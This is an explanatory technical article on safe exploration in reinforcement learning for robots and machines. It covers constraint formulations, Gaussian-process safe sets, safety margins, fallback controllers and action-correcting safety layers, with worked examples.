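# Safe exploration on robots and industrial machines: learning operating limits from measured data

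## Operating limits and the danger of learning them by trial

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine improve by trying things out while keeping every trial within the limits that protect the machine and the people near it. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions, receives a numerical reward for their results, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training on hardware is riskier than training in a video game, where a bad action only forces a restart. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that an action tried during training may damage the robot or its surroundings, or injure a person nearby.

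The Franka Research 3 is a research arm with seven joints. According to Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, its base joint can turn 2.9007 radians (about 166 degrees) to either side, at up to 2.62 radians per second, and a command beyond either limit aborts the motion at once. The arm's motors also heat up under load. Joint angle and motor temperature are safety signals, the term *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses for measured quantities that must stay within bounds. A safety signal's threshold is the value it must not cross, and each crossing is a violation.

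A program that has no knowledge of the arm and must learn to move parts quickly from one tray to another starts with more or less random movements and keeps those that earn reward. It has no data to distinguish a swing that ends just short of the stop from one that hits the stop until the arm has made both. A penalty for hitting the stop changes little, since the program learns of the penalty only by hitting the stop. One hit is seldom enough because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, the program has to violate the constraint often enough for the bad result to propagate back to the actions that led to it.

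### Three ways in which a limit can be unknown

Engineers usually know the threshold for a safety signal but not how the machine's actions will affect that signal. Manufacturers publish ratings for angles, torques, temperatures and pressures, but no datasheet lists the temperature of a particular motor after a particular movement with a particular load, or the pressure in a cooling loop one minute after a valve opens. The unknown is a function that takes the machine's present state and a proposed action and returns the next value of the safety signal. The learner has to find this function's constraint boundary, beyond which the signal crosses its threshold.

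Sometimes the threshold itself is unknown. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) tuned four control gains on Solo, a light four-legged robot, over fifty trials to make it jump as high as possible. Higher jumps draw more current. Too much current makes the supply voltage drop, the control boards switch to a safe mode, all the motors shut down and the robot crashes on landing. Nobody knew at what total current this would happen. Each successful jump gave a height and the sum of the peak currents in eight motors, but a failed jump showed only that it had failed. The statistical model estimated the threshold along with its other unknowns, at 112.34 amperes. The best jump drew about 104.5 amperes and reached 0.784 metres, about 13 centimetres higher than earlier manual tuning had achieved.

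That estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. A crash gives no current reading, so the measurements firmly establish only a lower bound on the threshold, which is the largest current measured in a successful jump. How far the estimate lies above that bound depends partly on the model's prior assumptions. The method also needs a robot that survives its failures, as Solo did, because a machine that breaks on its first crash can't provide more data.

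Danger can become apparent too late even when the engineer knows both the threshold and the effect of the actions. Suppose the Franka's base joint is turning at 2 radians per second with 0.15 radians left before its limit. Its angle and speed are both within their limits. But the joint can slow down by at most 10 radians per second squared, so it needs 2² / (2 × 10) = 0.2 radians to stop, and it will reach the limit still turning at 1 radian per second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control*, describe such a state as feasible but not viable, because it satisfies every limit now but no sequence of commands can keep it within them. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) likewise notes that a joint overshoots whenever it reaches its position limit with any speed left.

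Franka Robotics therefore ties the permitted speed to the distance remaining. For the base joint moving towards its limit, the formula is

permitted speed = √(2 × 6.0 × distance) − 0.6599,

capped at 2.62 radians per second and never below zero. Half a radian from the limit it allows 1.79 radians per second. At a tenth of a radian it allows 0.44, and over the last 0.036 radians none at all.

Heat does the same thing over minutes. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (2026) reports a run in which a wheeled four-legged robot drove over flat ground under its manufacturer's controller at a commanded 1 metre per second. Its hottest motor warmed continuously for 34 minutes and reached 84 °C, and the onboard controller shut the robot down. The air was at about 28 °C, so if the motor started near that temperature, it warmed by less than 2 °C a minute on average,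 too slowly for any single minute to look like a mistake. Such slow heating is hard to learn from in episodes, which are separate runs that each end with a reset. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), motor temperatures barely change within an episode, so a temperature penalty gives the learner almost no information.

### What staying within limits can mean

At each time step t the machine is in a state s (its joint angles, speeds, temperatures) and takes an action a. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, often a neural network. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

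E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E stands for the average over chance, r is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this expression protects the machine. Researchers add the protection as a constraint, and they do so in two quite different ways.

A cumulative-cost constraint attaches a cost c to unsafe behaviour and keeps the expected total below a budget d:

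E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Reward, cost and budget together make up a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework. A per-step constraint instead requires the safety signal to stay at or below its threshold at every moment.

The difference between the two matters a great deal on hardware. For example, suppose the cost is 1 for an episode in which a motor overheats and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and a budget of 0.1. A policy that overheats the motor in one episode out of ten meets this budget exactly. That may be acceptable if the motor has a thermal cut-out, but not otherwise. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes per-step constraints as significantly harder to handle, because the policy has to remain in the safe region at every step, whatever the random outcomes.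 If costs are never negative, setting the budget to zero removes the difference, because the average cost can be zero only if violations have zero probability.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a constraint that applies at each time step but limits only the expected cost there, so an individual run may still exceed the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes one that limits the total cost over a run without averaging across runs, so practically every run must comply. A claim that a robot "satisfied its constraints" is hard to interpret without knowing which type of constraint the experimenters checked.

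Ordinary safe reinforcement learning requires the final policy to be safe, and a learner can meet that requirement after thousands of violations during training, which are harmless if they all happen in a simulator. Safe exploration requires every policy that the machine runs while learning to be safe. The formulation of Wendl and colleagues tolerates poor performance in early episodes but requires every episode to stay within the budget. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) imposes the same requirement as a per-step constraint, and does not let the learner avoid a violation by halting the run just before it. Real machines often cannot stop that abruptly, as with a fast arm in mid-swing.

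### Why nobody can learn the boundary from nothing

Trials close to the constraint boundary are the most useful to a learner, both for improving performance and for gaining information. According to *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whenever a cumulative-cost constraint restricts the best policy, that policy lies exactly on the boundary. Solo's highest jump likewise came from gains close to those that made it crash. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, observe that under many common statistical models, among settings known to be safe, those with the most uncertain outcomes typically lie at the edge of the safe set. Measurements there provide the most information but are also the most likely to violate a constraint.

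Liaw and Plaut (2025) prove in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a learner cannot, in general, find out which actions are catastrophic without trying them. They compare two worlds in which a machine can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or run an existing policy. In one world, running the policy always earns a positive reward. In the other, it does damage that grows with the distance between the present situation and familiar ones. The machine gets no information from doing nothing, so if every situation it meets is far from familiar, it cannot tell the worlds apart without risking the damage. Any algorithm that runs the policy is therefore ruined in the bad world, and any that never runs it earns nothing in the good one.

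Yang and colleagues describe the same circular dependence in terms of the machine's model. The region in which a machine can safely operate depends on how accurately its model predicts the effects of actions, and the data that improve the model come only from inside that region. They prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it also reduce the uncertainty outside it. This requires some form of continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states must have similar effects. Even then, the region may stop growing before it includes everything that is truly safe, and it will probably never include a safe region separated from the starting one by an unsafe region.

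So the engineer has to supply some knowledge or a safeguard before learning starts. This may be an initial safe set, meaning settings or actions already known to be safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a simulation or knowledge of the field can often provide settings that are safe but perform poorly. It may also be a rough model with a reliable error margin, or a fallback controller that takes over when the learner may be heading for a violation. Practical methods usually need several of these. Wendl and colleagues, for instance, assume known limits on how abruptly the machine's behaviour can change, and a conservative policy that stays within the safety budget under every model still considered plausible. Every guarantee in this field depends on such assumptions, and holds on a given machine only as far as they do.

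### Predicting a safety signal from measurements

To carry information from settings that the machine has tried to settings that it has not, many methods use a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from measurements and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Its central ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values at two settings x and x′ go together. Given a list of measurements y, the prediction at a new setting x has the mean and variance

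μ(x) = m + kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k.

Here m is the guess before any data, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to zero. K is the table of kernel values between the measured settings, the bare k is the list of kernel values between the new setting and the measured ones, σ² is the variance of the sensor noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the starting guess, corrected by nearby measurements. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks near measurements.

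With one measurement, the matrices become single numbers. Suppose an engineer guesses that the peak motor temperature is 60 °C at any speed, give or take 10 °C, and the sensor noise is 1 °C. The kernel is 100 × exp(−(x − x′)² / 0.5), so similarity fades over roughly half a radian per second. One run at 1.0 radian per second gives 65 °C. At 1.2 radians per second, the kernel value is 92.3 and the predicted mean is 60 + (92.3 / 101) × 5 = 64.6 °C. The predicted variance is 100 − 92.3² / 101 = 15.6, which gives a standard deviation of 4.0 °C.

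| Speed (rad/s) | Mean (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Mean plus two standard deviations (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65.0 | 1.0 | 66.9 |
| 1.2 | 64.6 | 4.0 | 72.5 |
| 2.0 | 60.7 | 9.9 | 80.5 |

The means alone are misleading. They wrongly imply that the motor runs coolest at the highest speed, because far from any data the model's prediction returns to its starting guess. The last column avoids this error by giving a confidence bound, a value that the true temperature stays below with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold. With a threshold of 75 °C, a speed of 1.2 radians per second passes and 2.0 does not. The passing speeds, from about 0.71 to 1.29, form the estimated safe set, which contains the settings that the data so far show to be safe at the chosen confidence. Speeds below 0.71 also fail, because the model doesn't include the assumption that slower means cooler.

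How many standard deviations to add is a real decision. If the model is right, a single prediction exceeds its mean by more than two standard deviations about 2.3 percent of the time. Fifty trials placed right at that edge would then produce about one violation. Berkenkamp and colleagues instead choose the multiplier √β so that the bounds hold for all settings and all trials together with probability at least 1 − δ:

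√β = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

In this formula, γ is the most the measurements could reveal about the true function, and B is an upper limit on that function's irregularity, as judged by the chosen kernel. Engineers cannot measure B directly, so they have to choose it. If they set it too low, the bounds will be narrow and the guarantee will not apply.

A Lipschitz bound expresses smoothness more crudely. It is an upper limit L on how fast a function g can change as its input changes:

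|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|.

If the motor's peak temperature rises by at most L = 20 °C for each extra radian per second, and the upper confidence bound at 1.0 radian per second is 66.9 °C, then the temperature stays under 75 °C up to a speed of 1.0 + (75 − 66.9) / 20, or about 1.4 radians per second. SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning controllers, expands its safe set in this way. If the true limit were 40 °C per radian per second, the motor could reach 83 °C at the speed just declared safe, while an L set far too high would shrink the step until the machine learned almost nothing. Some signals have no usable L. The survey of contact-rich tasks by Zhang and colleagues describes their dynamics as discontinuous. When a gripper meets a table, the force on it can jump within a movement too small for earlier measurements to predict the change.

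## Setting thresholds, margins, a fallback and the first safe data

Before a learner moves anything, an engineer has to choose safety signals that rise early enough to leave time for a response. A gripper's contact force is a poor choice because it jumps suddenly.

Motor temperature rises slowly, and its readings arrive late. According to the thermal model in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, fitted to a four-legged Unitree Go2, the displayed reading lags the motor's temperature by 12.2 seconds. An extra 10 watts of heat in one motor warms it by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by roughly twenty degrees once the temperature settles. Torque, which the robot estimates from motor current, responds almost at once and causes most of the heat, so it is worth logging as well.

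### Finding the threshold

The data sheet is the first place to look for a limit. If the manufacturer does not publish one, the machine's protective shutdowns may indicate it. The maker of the wheeled Go2-W has not disclosed the temperature at which the robot shuts down. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* puts it at about 85 °C, between the shutdown at 84 °C mentioned earlier and another at 86 °C. With so few observations, 84 °C is the safer threshold. This shutdown temperature may be well below the temperature that damages a motor.

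A careful test can find a joint's angle limit directly. Many robots have encoders that measure only changes in position, so the joint's actual position is unknown after each start. Engineers solve this by homing, in which the joint moves gently until it reaches a mechanical end stop. A motor turning slowly and freely needs little current, but when the stop blocks it, a speed controller raises the current. *A Hybrid Hinge-Beam Continuum Robot with Passive Safety Capping* (2025) shows this pattern on a cable-driven robot, where motor torque rose slowly during free motion and then steeply to 1.4 newton-metres at the stop.

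Kollmorgen's *HOME.IPEAK*, a manual page for a motor drive, describes a separate current limit for the search. The drive restores the normal limit before the motor moves away from the stop. Nanotec's *Homing* defines contact by a minimum current and the time for which the current must stay above it, so that a brief friction peak doesn't count as a stop. A simpler method, from Open Dynamic Robot Initiative's *Homing of the Joints*, applies a small fixed torque, such as 0.2 newton-metres, until the joint stops moving. The software then adds an offset to set the zero position. For a joint with a range of 180 degrees, an offset of −90 degrees from the upper stop puts zero in the middle.

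This method can't be used on stops that are too fragile to hit, and it gives the wrong range if the joint hits something else first. If a box blocks the joint 30 degrees before its upper stop, the software places the whole range 30 degrees too low, and a later command well inside the recorded limits can drive the joint into its lower stop. Searching in both directions and comparing the measured range with the design drawing would expose the error. Soft stops cause smaller errors, because the recorded position depends on how hard the joint pushes. The Open Dynamic Robot Initiative recommends releasing the torque and waiting before recording the position, provided that the joint stays in place.

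Separate limits for each joint may still allow dangerous combinations of angles. Max Planck Society's *About the Robot Platform* lists limits for the TriFinger, a research robot with three fingers of three joints each: −0.33 to 1.0 radians for the upper joint, 0 to 1.57 for the middle and −2.7 to 0 for the lower. These limits allow every joint to be at zero, but the fingers would then point straight down and collide with the floor. An engineer would need a further safety signal, such as the height of the fingertip, to rule that out.

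### Calculating the margin

The learner should work to a stricter limit than the threshold, because the sensor is imperfect and its readings are late. Take a motor with a threshold of 80 °C. Three standard deviations of sensor noise come to 1.5 °C. The motor heats by at most 0.2 °C per second, and the sensor lags by 12 seconds, so the true temperature may be 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 °C above the reading. The working limit is

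80 − 1.5 − 2.4 = 76.1 °C.

The heating rate is worth checking because the largest deduction depends on it. In the Go2's thermal model, each motor has a heat capacity of 421 joules per degree, so heating one by 0.2 °C per second takes about 84 watts more than it can dissipate. An engineer can compare this figure with the power the motor actually draws. The calculation also assumes that heating stops as soon as the reading reaches the limit. If the machine needs another 5 seconds to shed its load, the temperature may rise by another 1 °C, so the limit falls to 75.1 °C. For a moving joint, the corresponding allowance is the braking distance.

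Nuclear engineers have long made this kind of calculation for the instruments that trigger protective action. *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorses a standard that treats random errors separately from other errors. The allowance for each independent random error must cover 95 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence given the amount of data. Errors that are not random may be added in full. The lag in the example is one of these, because the reading is always too low during heating.

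Drift is harder to classify. The guide mentions a sensor that may drift by 0.25 percent of its range every six months and goes two years between calibrations. If the drift always goes the same way, the four periods add up to 1 percent. If the drift in each period is independent of the others, the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.5 percent. On a sensor with a range of 150 °C, these figures equal 1.5 °C and 0.75 °C. Without evidence that the drift is random, it is prudent to use the larger figure, which would lower the original limit to 74.6 °C.

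### What the fallback controller must be able to do

A machine needs a fallback that acts when a signal reaches the working limit. In *TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020), the software replaces the command for a joint that has left its range with one that pushes the joint back. If the joint has gone much too far, the software stops the robot with an error. Every command passes through a back-end that can run in a separate process from the user's program, so the back-end's checks apply whatever that program does.

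Pushing back works if the machine can still recover. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which it cannot. A system has two quantities, and the first must stay at or below 1. At each step, the first becomes half its old value plus the old value of the second, and the action sets the new value of the second. The system starts at 0.5 and 0. An action of 1 lowers the first quantity to 0.25, which looks safer, but raises the second to 1. On the next step the first quantity becomes 0.125 + 1 = 1.125, and no action can prevent it.

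A fallback controller therefore has to take over while recovery is still possible. The engineer should test it from the worst states in which the learner could hand over control, such as the highest speed with the heaviest load and the hottest motors. After taking over, the controller must keep the machine safe until someone intervenes, without causing harm itself. For example, cutting the power is safe for a fan-cooled motor on a bench but makes a jumping robot fall.

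*Self-Building Labs* (2026) uses two kinds of stop for a laboratory arm. After a cancelled command or a timing fault, the arm slows to a stop along its planned path within 2 seconds. After a controller error or an unexpected state, the software triggers the emergency stop. The program that executes movements checks only joint limits, so the slower stop relies on the planner's earlier check for collisions in a digital model. That check still applies during the stop because the arm stays on its planned path.

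In process plants the fallback is often a conventional controller, and the range over which it works needs checking too. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) assumes a controller that stabilises a linear model of the process, but the real process also has an unknown nonlinear part. Stability in the linear model is good evidence that the controller will stabilise the real process near its normal operating point. Anyone who wants to use such a controller as a fallback would have to test it further from that point. A cautious policy, learned or designed beforehand, can also serve as the fallback.

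Emergency stops and hardware cut-outs should be separate from both the learner and the fallback. A cut-out that depended on the learner's model would fail when the model was wrong, which is when a cut-out is most needed. *Identification of Hip and Knee Joint Impedance During the Swing Phase* (2021) describes layered protection for an actuator used in walking experiments with people. Near 70 degrees from neutral, a limiter slows the motor, and beyond that angle it blocks further outward movement. At 75 degrees the monitoring software switches the motor off, and at 77 degrees the drive unit does so itself. The experimenter and the user each have an emergency button within reach. The small gaps between the angles prevent a slight overshoot from shutting the system down.

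An operator with an emergency stop can also respond to dangers that the machine has no signal for. On one outdoor run, the Go2-W had to enter the oncoming lane to get round a parked truck. It could not detect fast vehicles, and the spot was hidden from oncoming drivers. The operator pressed the emergency stop and let the robot continue after a vehicle had passed.

### Where the first safe data come from

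Operating logs are the easiest source of safe first data, because the machine has already performed the actions in them without breaking. *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023), a competition in learning from recorded data, used a cluster of seven robots built to run day and night without supervision. Their software limits torque and joint position, and each robot runs a self-test after every run.

Logs from ordinary operation can be misleading, though. If a plant always speeds up its fans when the air gets warm, high fan speeds and high temperatures appear together in the log, and someone who fits a model carelessly would conclude that fans heat the air. Lu and colleagues therefore require the actions to vary enough independently of the conditions, for instance at random, for the estimates to converge to the true values.

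A planned run with an existing controller avoids much of this problem. The Go2's thermal model came from two runs of over four hours each, under the manufacturer's controller. The experimenters varied speed, load and stance, and arranged the segments so that the hottest motor stayed below the shutdown temperature. In the run with a load, the robot rested for 20 minutes between walks. In each of 21 later recordings, the model's typical error for the hottest motor was at most 1.65 °C.

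An expert can often name one safe setting, such as running a cooling plant's fans at high speed. That is a good place to start, but data from a single setting doesn't show what happens when the setting changes.

A simulator can supply the missing information, including data from beyond the threshold, at no risk to the machine, but its errors carry over into the learner's estimates. When the Go2 walked under a policy trained in simulation, its hottest motor was heading for a temperature 0.8 °C above the simulated figure without a load and 4.6 °C above it with a 5-kilogram load. The 4.6 °C error is larger than the 3.9 °C margin in the example above.

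A close match on one kind of data also does not prove that a model is right. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated seven-joint arm that reproduced camera images almost equally well. One misplaced the end of the arm by 2.5 millimetres on average and the other by 34 millimetres. Engineers should check a simulator against a direct measurement of the safety signal before relying on it for a starting set.

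The remaining option is to make small random changes on the real machine. Ghadirzadeh, Bütepage and colleagues (2016), in *Self-learning and adaptation in a sensorimotor framework*, gave the arm of a PR2 robot 20 random motor commands over about 12 seconds and trained a Gaussian process on the results. The robot had no model while it carried out these commands, so fixed limits on torque, speed and joint position protected it. Such limits suit an arm but offer less protection against heat or pressure, which can build up over many individually modest actions.

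The method in Liu and Khosravi's *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (2026) does not need informative data to start. It begins with a deliberately wide range of possible linear models and picks inputs that keep the output within bounds with high probability. It learns slowly at first and uses less cautious inputs as the range narrows. They tested it only in simulation, and it still needs a stable system and an initial range wide enough to include the true model. Other methods have stricter requirements. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), for example, requires the machine to start inside a known safe set, which expands as data rule out possible models.

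### Growing a region of safe actions around one known action

Lu and colleagues start from a nominal safe action, which keeps the system within its limits if applied continuously. For a data centre, they suggest high fan speed and high water flow, which are expensive but keep the air cool. This action is also the fallback, because it eventually brings the system back within its limits after routine excursions, though not after a major equipment failure. The learner then tries actions within a small ball around the nominal action, uses the results to improve its model, and enlarges the ball.

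The principle is clearest with one temperature and one control. Let x be the temperature's deviation in °C from its level at the nominal fan speed, and u the percentage cut in that speed. At each step,

x(next) = 0.9x + bu,

so nine tenths of the present deviation remains and the cut adds some more. The deviation may reach 3 °C. A constant cut settles where x = 0.9x + bu, which gives x = 10bu. If the engineer knows only that b lies between 0.02 and 0.06, the worst case is x = 0.6u, and the largest permissible cut is 5 percent. The learner may also vary the cut freely between zero and 5 percent. From any deviation up to 3 °C, the next is at most 0.9 × 3 + 0.06 × 5 = 3 °C.

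Checking only one step ahead would be dangerous. A 50 percent cut would pass the test because it adds at most 3 °C in the first step, but the deviation could reach 30 °C if the cut continued.

Suppose that data collected within the 5 percent range narrow b to between 0.035 and 0.045. The worst case becomes x = 0.45u, and the permissible cut rises to 6.7 percent. Larger cuts in the early trials narrow b much faster. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per step, the estimate of b after n steps at a cut of u has a standard error of 0.1 / (u√n). Estimating b to within 0.005, at two standard errors, takes 64 steps at a 5 percent cut but 1,600 at a 1 percent cut. With 30-second steps, the 5 percent cut takes about half an hour and the 1 percent cut more than 13 hours.

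The example is optimistic because it treats the 0.9 as known and ignores the disturbances when setting the limit. If the true figure is 0.92, the deviation settles at 12.5bu, and the 5 percent cut that was considered safe could lead to 3.75 °C. The disturbances make the temperature vary around its settled value with a standard deviation of about 0.23 °C, so a plant that settles at exactly 3 °C would be over the threshold about half the time. Leaving room for three standard deviations reduces the first cut from 5 percent to about 3.8 percent.

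The full method handles many temperatures and controls at once, and treats both the 0.9 and the b as uncertain. From the data it calculates the best-fitting model and an error radius around it that contains the true model with, say, 95 percent confidence. For a proposed ball of actions, it searches for the combination of model and action sequence that pushes a signal furthest towards its threshold. The algorithm doubles the ball's radius until the search finds a violation, then looks for the largest radius that passes between the last two tried. Because the search is approximate, it may miss the worst combination, so a ball that passes has met a demanding test but is not proven safe. Lu and colleagues also derive a formula that bounds the worst case, but they expect it to be far too cautious for practical use.

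They tried the method in simulation, using a modified model of one Google data centre cooling unit, with five state variables and two controls. Exploration in a working data centre came later. The ball of permitted actions shrank as the model error grew, and above an error of about 2.15 percent it contained only the nominal action. After 20,000 steps, exploration from a single ball gave an actual model error of 0.0075. Exploration from up to 14 balls, each centred on an action already shown to be safe, reduced this to 0.0045. On one real unit, 20,000 steps would take about 166 hours, although a data centre could divide the work among many units. The experiments required only the expected temperatures to stay within limits, so they did not solve the problem of random disturbances.

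### How a bad start shows itself

A wrong starting assumption usually produces measurements outside the predicted range, and a cautious first trial can reveal it with little risk. In the fan example, a 2 percent cut should settle between 0.4 and 1.2 °C. If it settles at 1.5 °C, then b is 0.075, and the assumed range was wrong. A deviation of 1.5 °C is half of what is permitted, whereas the 5 percent cut would have exceeded the limit by reaching 3.75 °C. Frequent interventions by the fallback at supposedly safe settings also suggest a wrong starting assumption.

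The distance between a bad prediction and earlier measurements helps identify the cause of the error. Ghadirzadeh and colleagues treat an error far from any earlier measurement as a sign of too little data, and an error close to one as a sign that the machine or its load has changed. After an error close to an earlier measurement, the old data no longer describe the machine, so the engineer should return to the nominal action and measure again.

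When a motor's load is removed, the reading from a delayed temperature sensor keeps rising for a while, although the motor has begun to cool. A learning algorithm that ignores this delay may wrongly predict that reducing the load heats the motor. A short test at a low temperature is enough to measure the delay. The operator applies a moderate load, removes it, and times how long the reading takes to start falling.

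## Correcting each action before it reaches the motors

Once the machine has a threshold, a fallback and some initial data, the learner can begin choosing its own actions. Its early choices are close to random, so software has to check each one before the motors carry it out. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues built this check into a short calculation, called a safety layer, that runs between the policy and the machine. For every action, the layer predicts the next value of the safety signal. If the prediction exceeds the limit, the layer substitutes the nearest action predicted to stay within it.

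### The smallest change that passes

The prediction is linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

Here c(s) is the current value of the safety signal, c(s′) is its value one step later, and a is the list of numbers that make up the action. The list g(s) gives the signal's sensitivity to each of those numbers. These sensitivities vary with the state, so a small neural network estimates them. Engineers train the network on logged single steps, each with a state, an action and the next state, by minimising the squared difference between predicted and recorded signals. They don't need to know which controller produced the log. This is useful with old plant data, where operators and software have often shared control.

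The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's choice whose predicted signal stays at or below the limit C. With a linear prediction and a single limit, the answer takes two lines:

λ = max(0, (c(s) + gᵀa − C) / gᵀg)

safe action = a − λg.

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. If there is no excess, λ is zero and the action goes through unchanged.

For example, suppose a joint is at 1.40 radians with a limit of 1.50, sensitivities of (0.05, 0.02) and a proposed action of (3, 1). The predicted angle is 1.40 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 1.57 radians, which is 0.07 over the limit. The multiplier λ is 0.07 / (0.05² + 0.02²), or about 24.1, and the corrected action is about (1.79, 0.52). The first component falls more because it has more effect on the angle.

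This correction puts the joint exactly on its limit, leaving no margin for a wrong estimate. If the first sensitivity is 0.06, the corrected action takes the joint to 1.518 radians. With a stricter working limit of 1.45 radians, the correction would have reduced the action to about (0.93, 0.17), and the same error would have taken the joint only to 1.459 radians.

The two-line formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Suppose the proposed action is (3, 2) and each number must be at most 1. The formula corrects only for the limit with the larger multiplier, so it returns (1, 2), which still breaks the second limit. Dalal and colleagues found that places where limits meet caused no trouble in their tests. For machines whose limits often coincide, they suggest merging several signals into one, such as the distance to the nearest of two walls, or using a general solver, which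 takes longer to run.

### Four simulated tasks and the failure of penalties

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the learner set a ball's velocity, in one dimension or three, to follow a target that moved every two seconds. In the other two, it fired a spaceship's thrusters to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode. The learner ran ten times on each task with different random seeds, with an evaluation episode after each training episode. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode in any run ended in a violation.

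The alternative was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the object came near a boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and at every width a substantial share of episodes still ended in violations. The best width varied between tasks with no clear pattern, so an engineer could not have chosen it in advance. In the spaceship tasks the penalties also made performance worse, and only the learner with the safety layer found a good policy.

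Under a penalty, a learner can also earn more reward by risking a violation than by avoiding it. The spaceship tasks gave a reward of 1,000 at the target, a penalty of the same size, and a discount factor of 0.99 per step. For example, a direct route might hit a wall one time in ten, while a safe route takes 25 steps longer. At the moment the direct route would end, its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800, and the safe route's value is 1,000 × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 778. A learner that maximises reward will therefore choose the direct route. A larger penalty would reverse this choice, but the learner would still choose the riskier route under some other combination of risk and delay.

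The layer prevented violations only once it had its data, and collecting that data was not safe. For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each of which ended at a time limit or at a violation. On a real arm, those violations would have meant hitting the joint stops. The researchers compare the early endings to a plant where a conservative controller takes over at a limit stricter than the real threshold. Collecting the same data in such a plant would do no harm, but they ran no experiments on hardware.

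*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) describes a more recent learned layer that also relies on unsafe examples. Its correction was trained on 100,000 simulated state-action pairs from a random policy, about half of them unsafe.

 It counts an action as safe if no violation follows immediately, so it also looks only one step ahead.

More accurate predictions did not always make the layer safer. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal better than when they chose a new random action at every step, but the layer worked less well. A plausible reason is that the layer depends on the sensitivities, and a log in which the action rarely changes contains little information about them. Engineers should therefore measure the model's error in predicting the effect of changing the action, as well as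 its overall error.

Engineers now apply the same kind of correction to much larger policies. In *ActSafeGuard* (2026), projecting the actions of a pretrained manipulation policy onto fixed position limits lowered its average success on four tasks only from 75.25 to 74.75 percent. But the nearest safe action may be one that the policy would hardly ever produce, and a poor choice for the task. *CS-Pi* (2026) addresses this by correcting the action, adding some random noise to it and running the policy again from there, until the result is safe and plausible for the policy. On hardware, it completed the task safely in 55 percent of trials, against 40 percent for plain projection. It corrects short sequences of actions, and it cannot recover if a sequence is safe in itself but has no safe continuation.

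### When the next step is already too late

A joint like the Franka's base joint, turning at 2 radians per second and able to brake at 10 radians per second squared, needs 0.2 radians to stop. If its limit is 1.50 radians, it has to start braking by 1.30. If it is still moving at 2 radians per second when it reaches 1.40, no correction can stop it before the limit.

A one-step check misses this even if its predictions are perfect. With a control step of 0.01 seconds, the joint moves 0.02 radians per step, so the check allows full speed until the joint is 0.02 radians from the limit. Stopping there would take 100 radians per second squared, ten times what the motor can deliver. The linear formula also predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero, which is correct if the action sets the joint's velocity but wrong if it sets a force, because a moving joint coasts.

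*FAITH* (2026) uses "feasible set" for the states that Zhang, Wang and colleagues call viable. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines the set more narrowly, as only the states from which the current policy stays safe. A joint at 1.25 radians moving at 2 radians per second can still stop in time, so its state is feasible in the broader sense. If the current policy waits until 1.35 radians to brake, the joint will hit the limit, so the narrower definition excludes this state.

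A fixed margin is the simplest remedy. Dalal and colleagues kept their spaceship 0.05 from each wall of a corridor 1 unit wide, which was enough in that task. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Experiment Design in Parameter Identification of Mechatronic Systems* (2026) limits a rotor rig with a range of 45 degrees to 40, to allow for inertia. But braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the joint in the example needs 0.05 radians to stop from 1 radian per second and 0.8 from 4. A margin wide enough for the top speed would also keep slow, harmless movements out of much of the range, so the better methods take speed into account.

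### Keeping a braking motion in reserve

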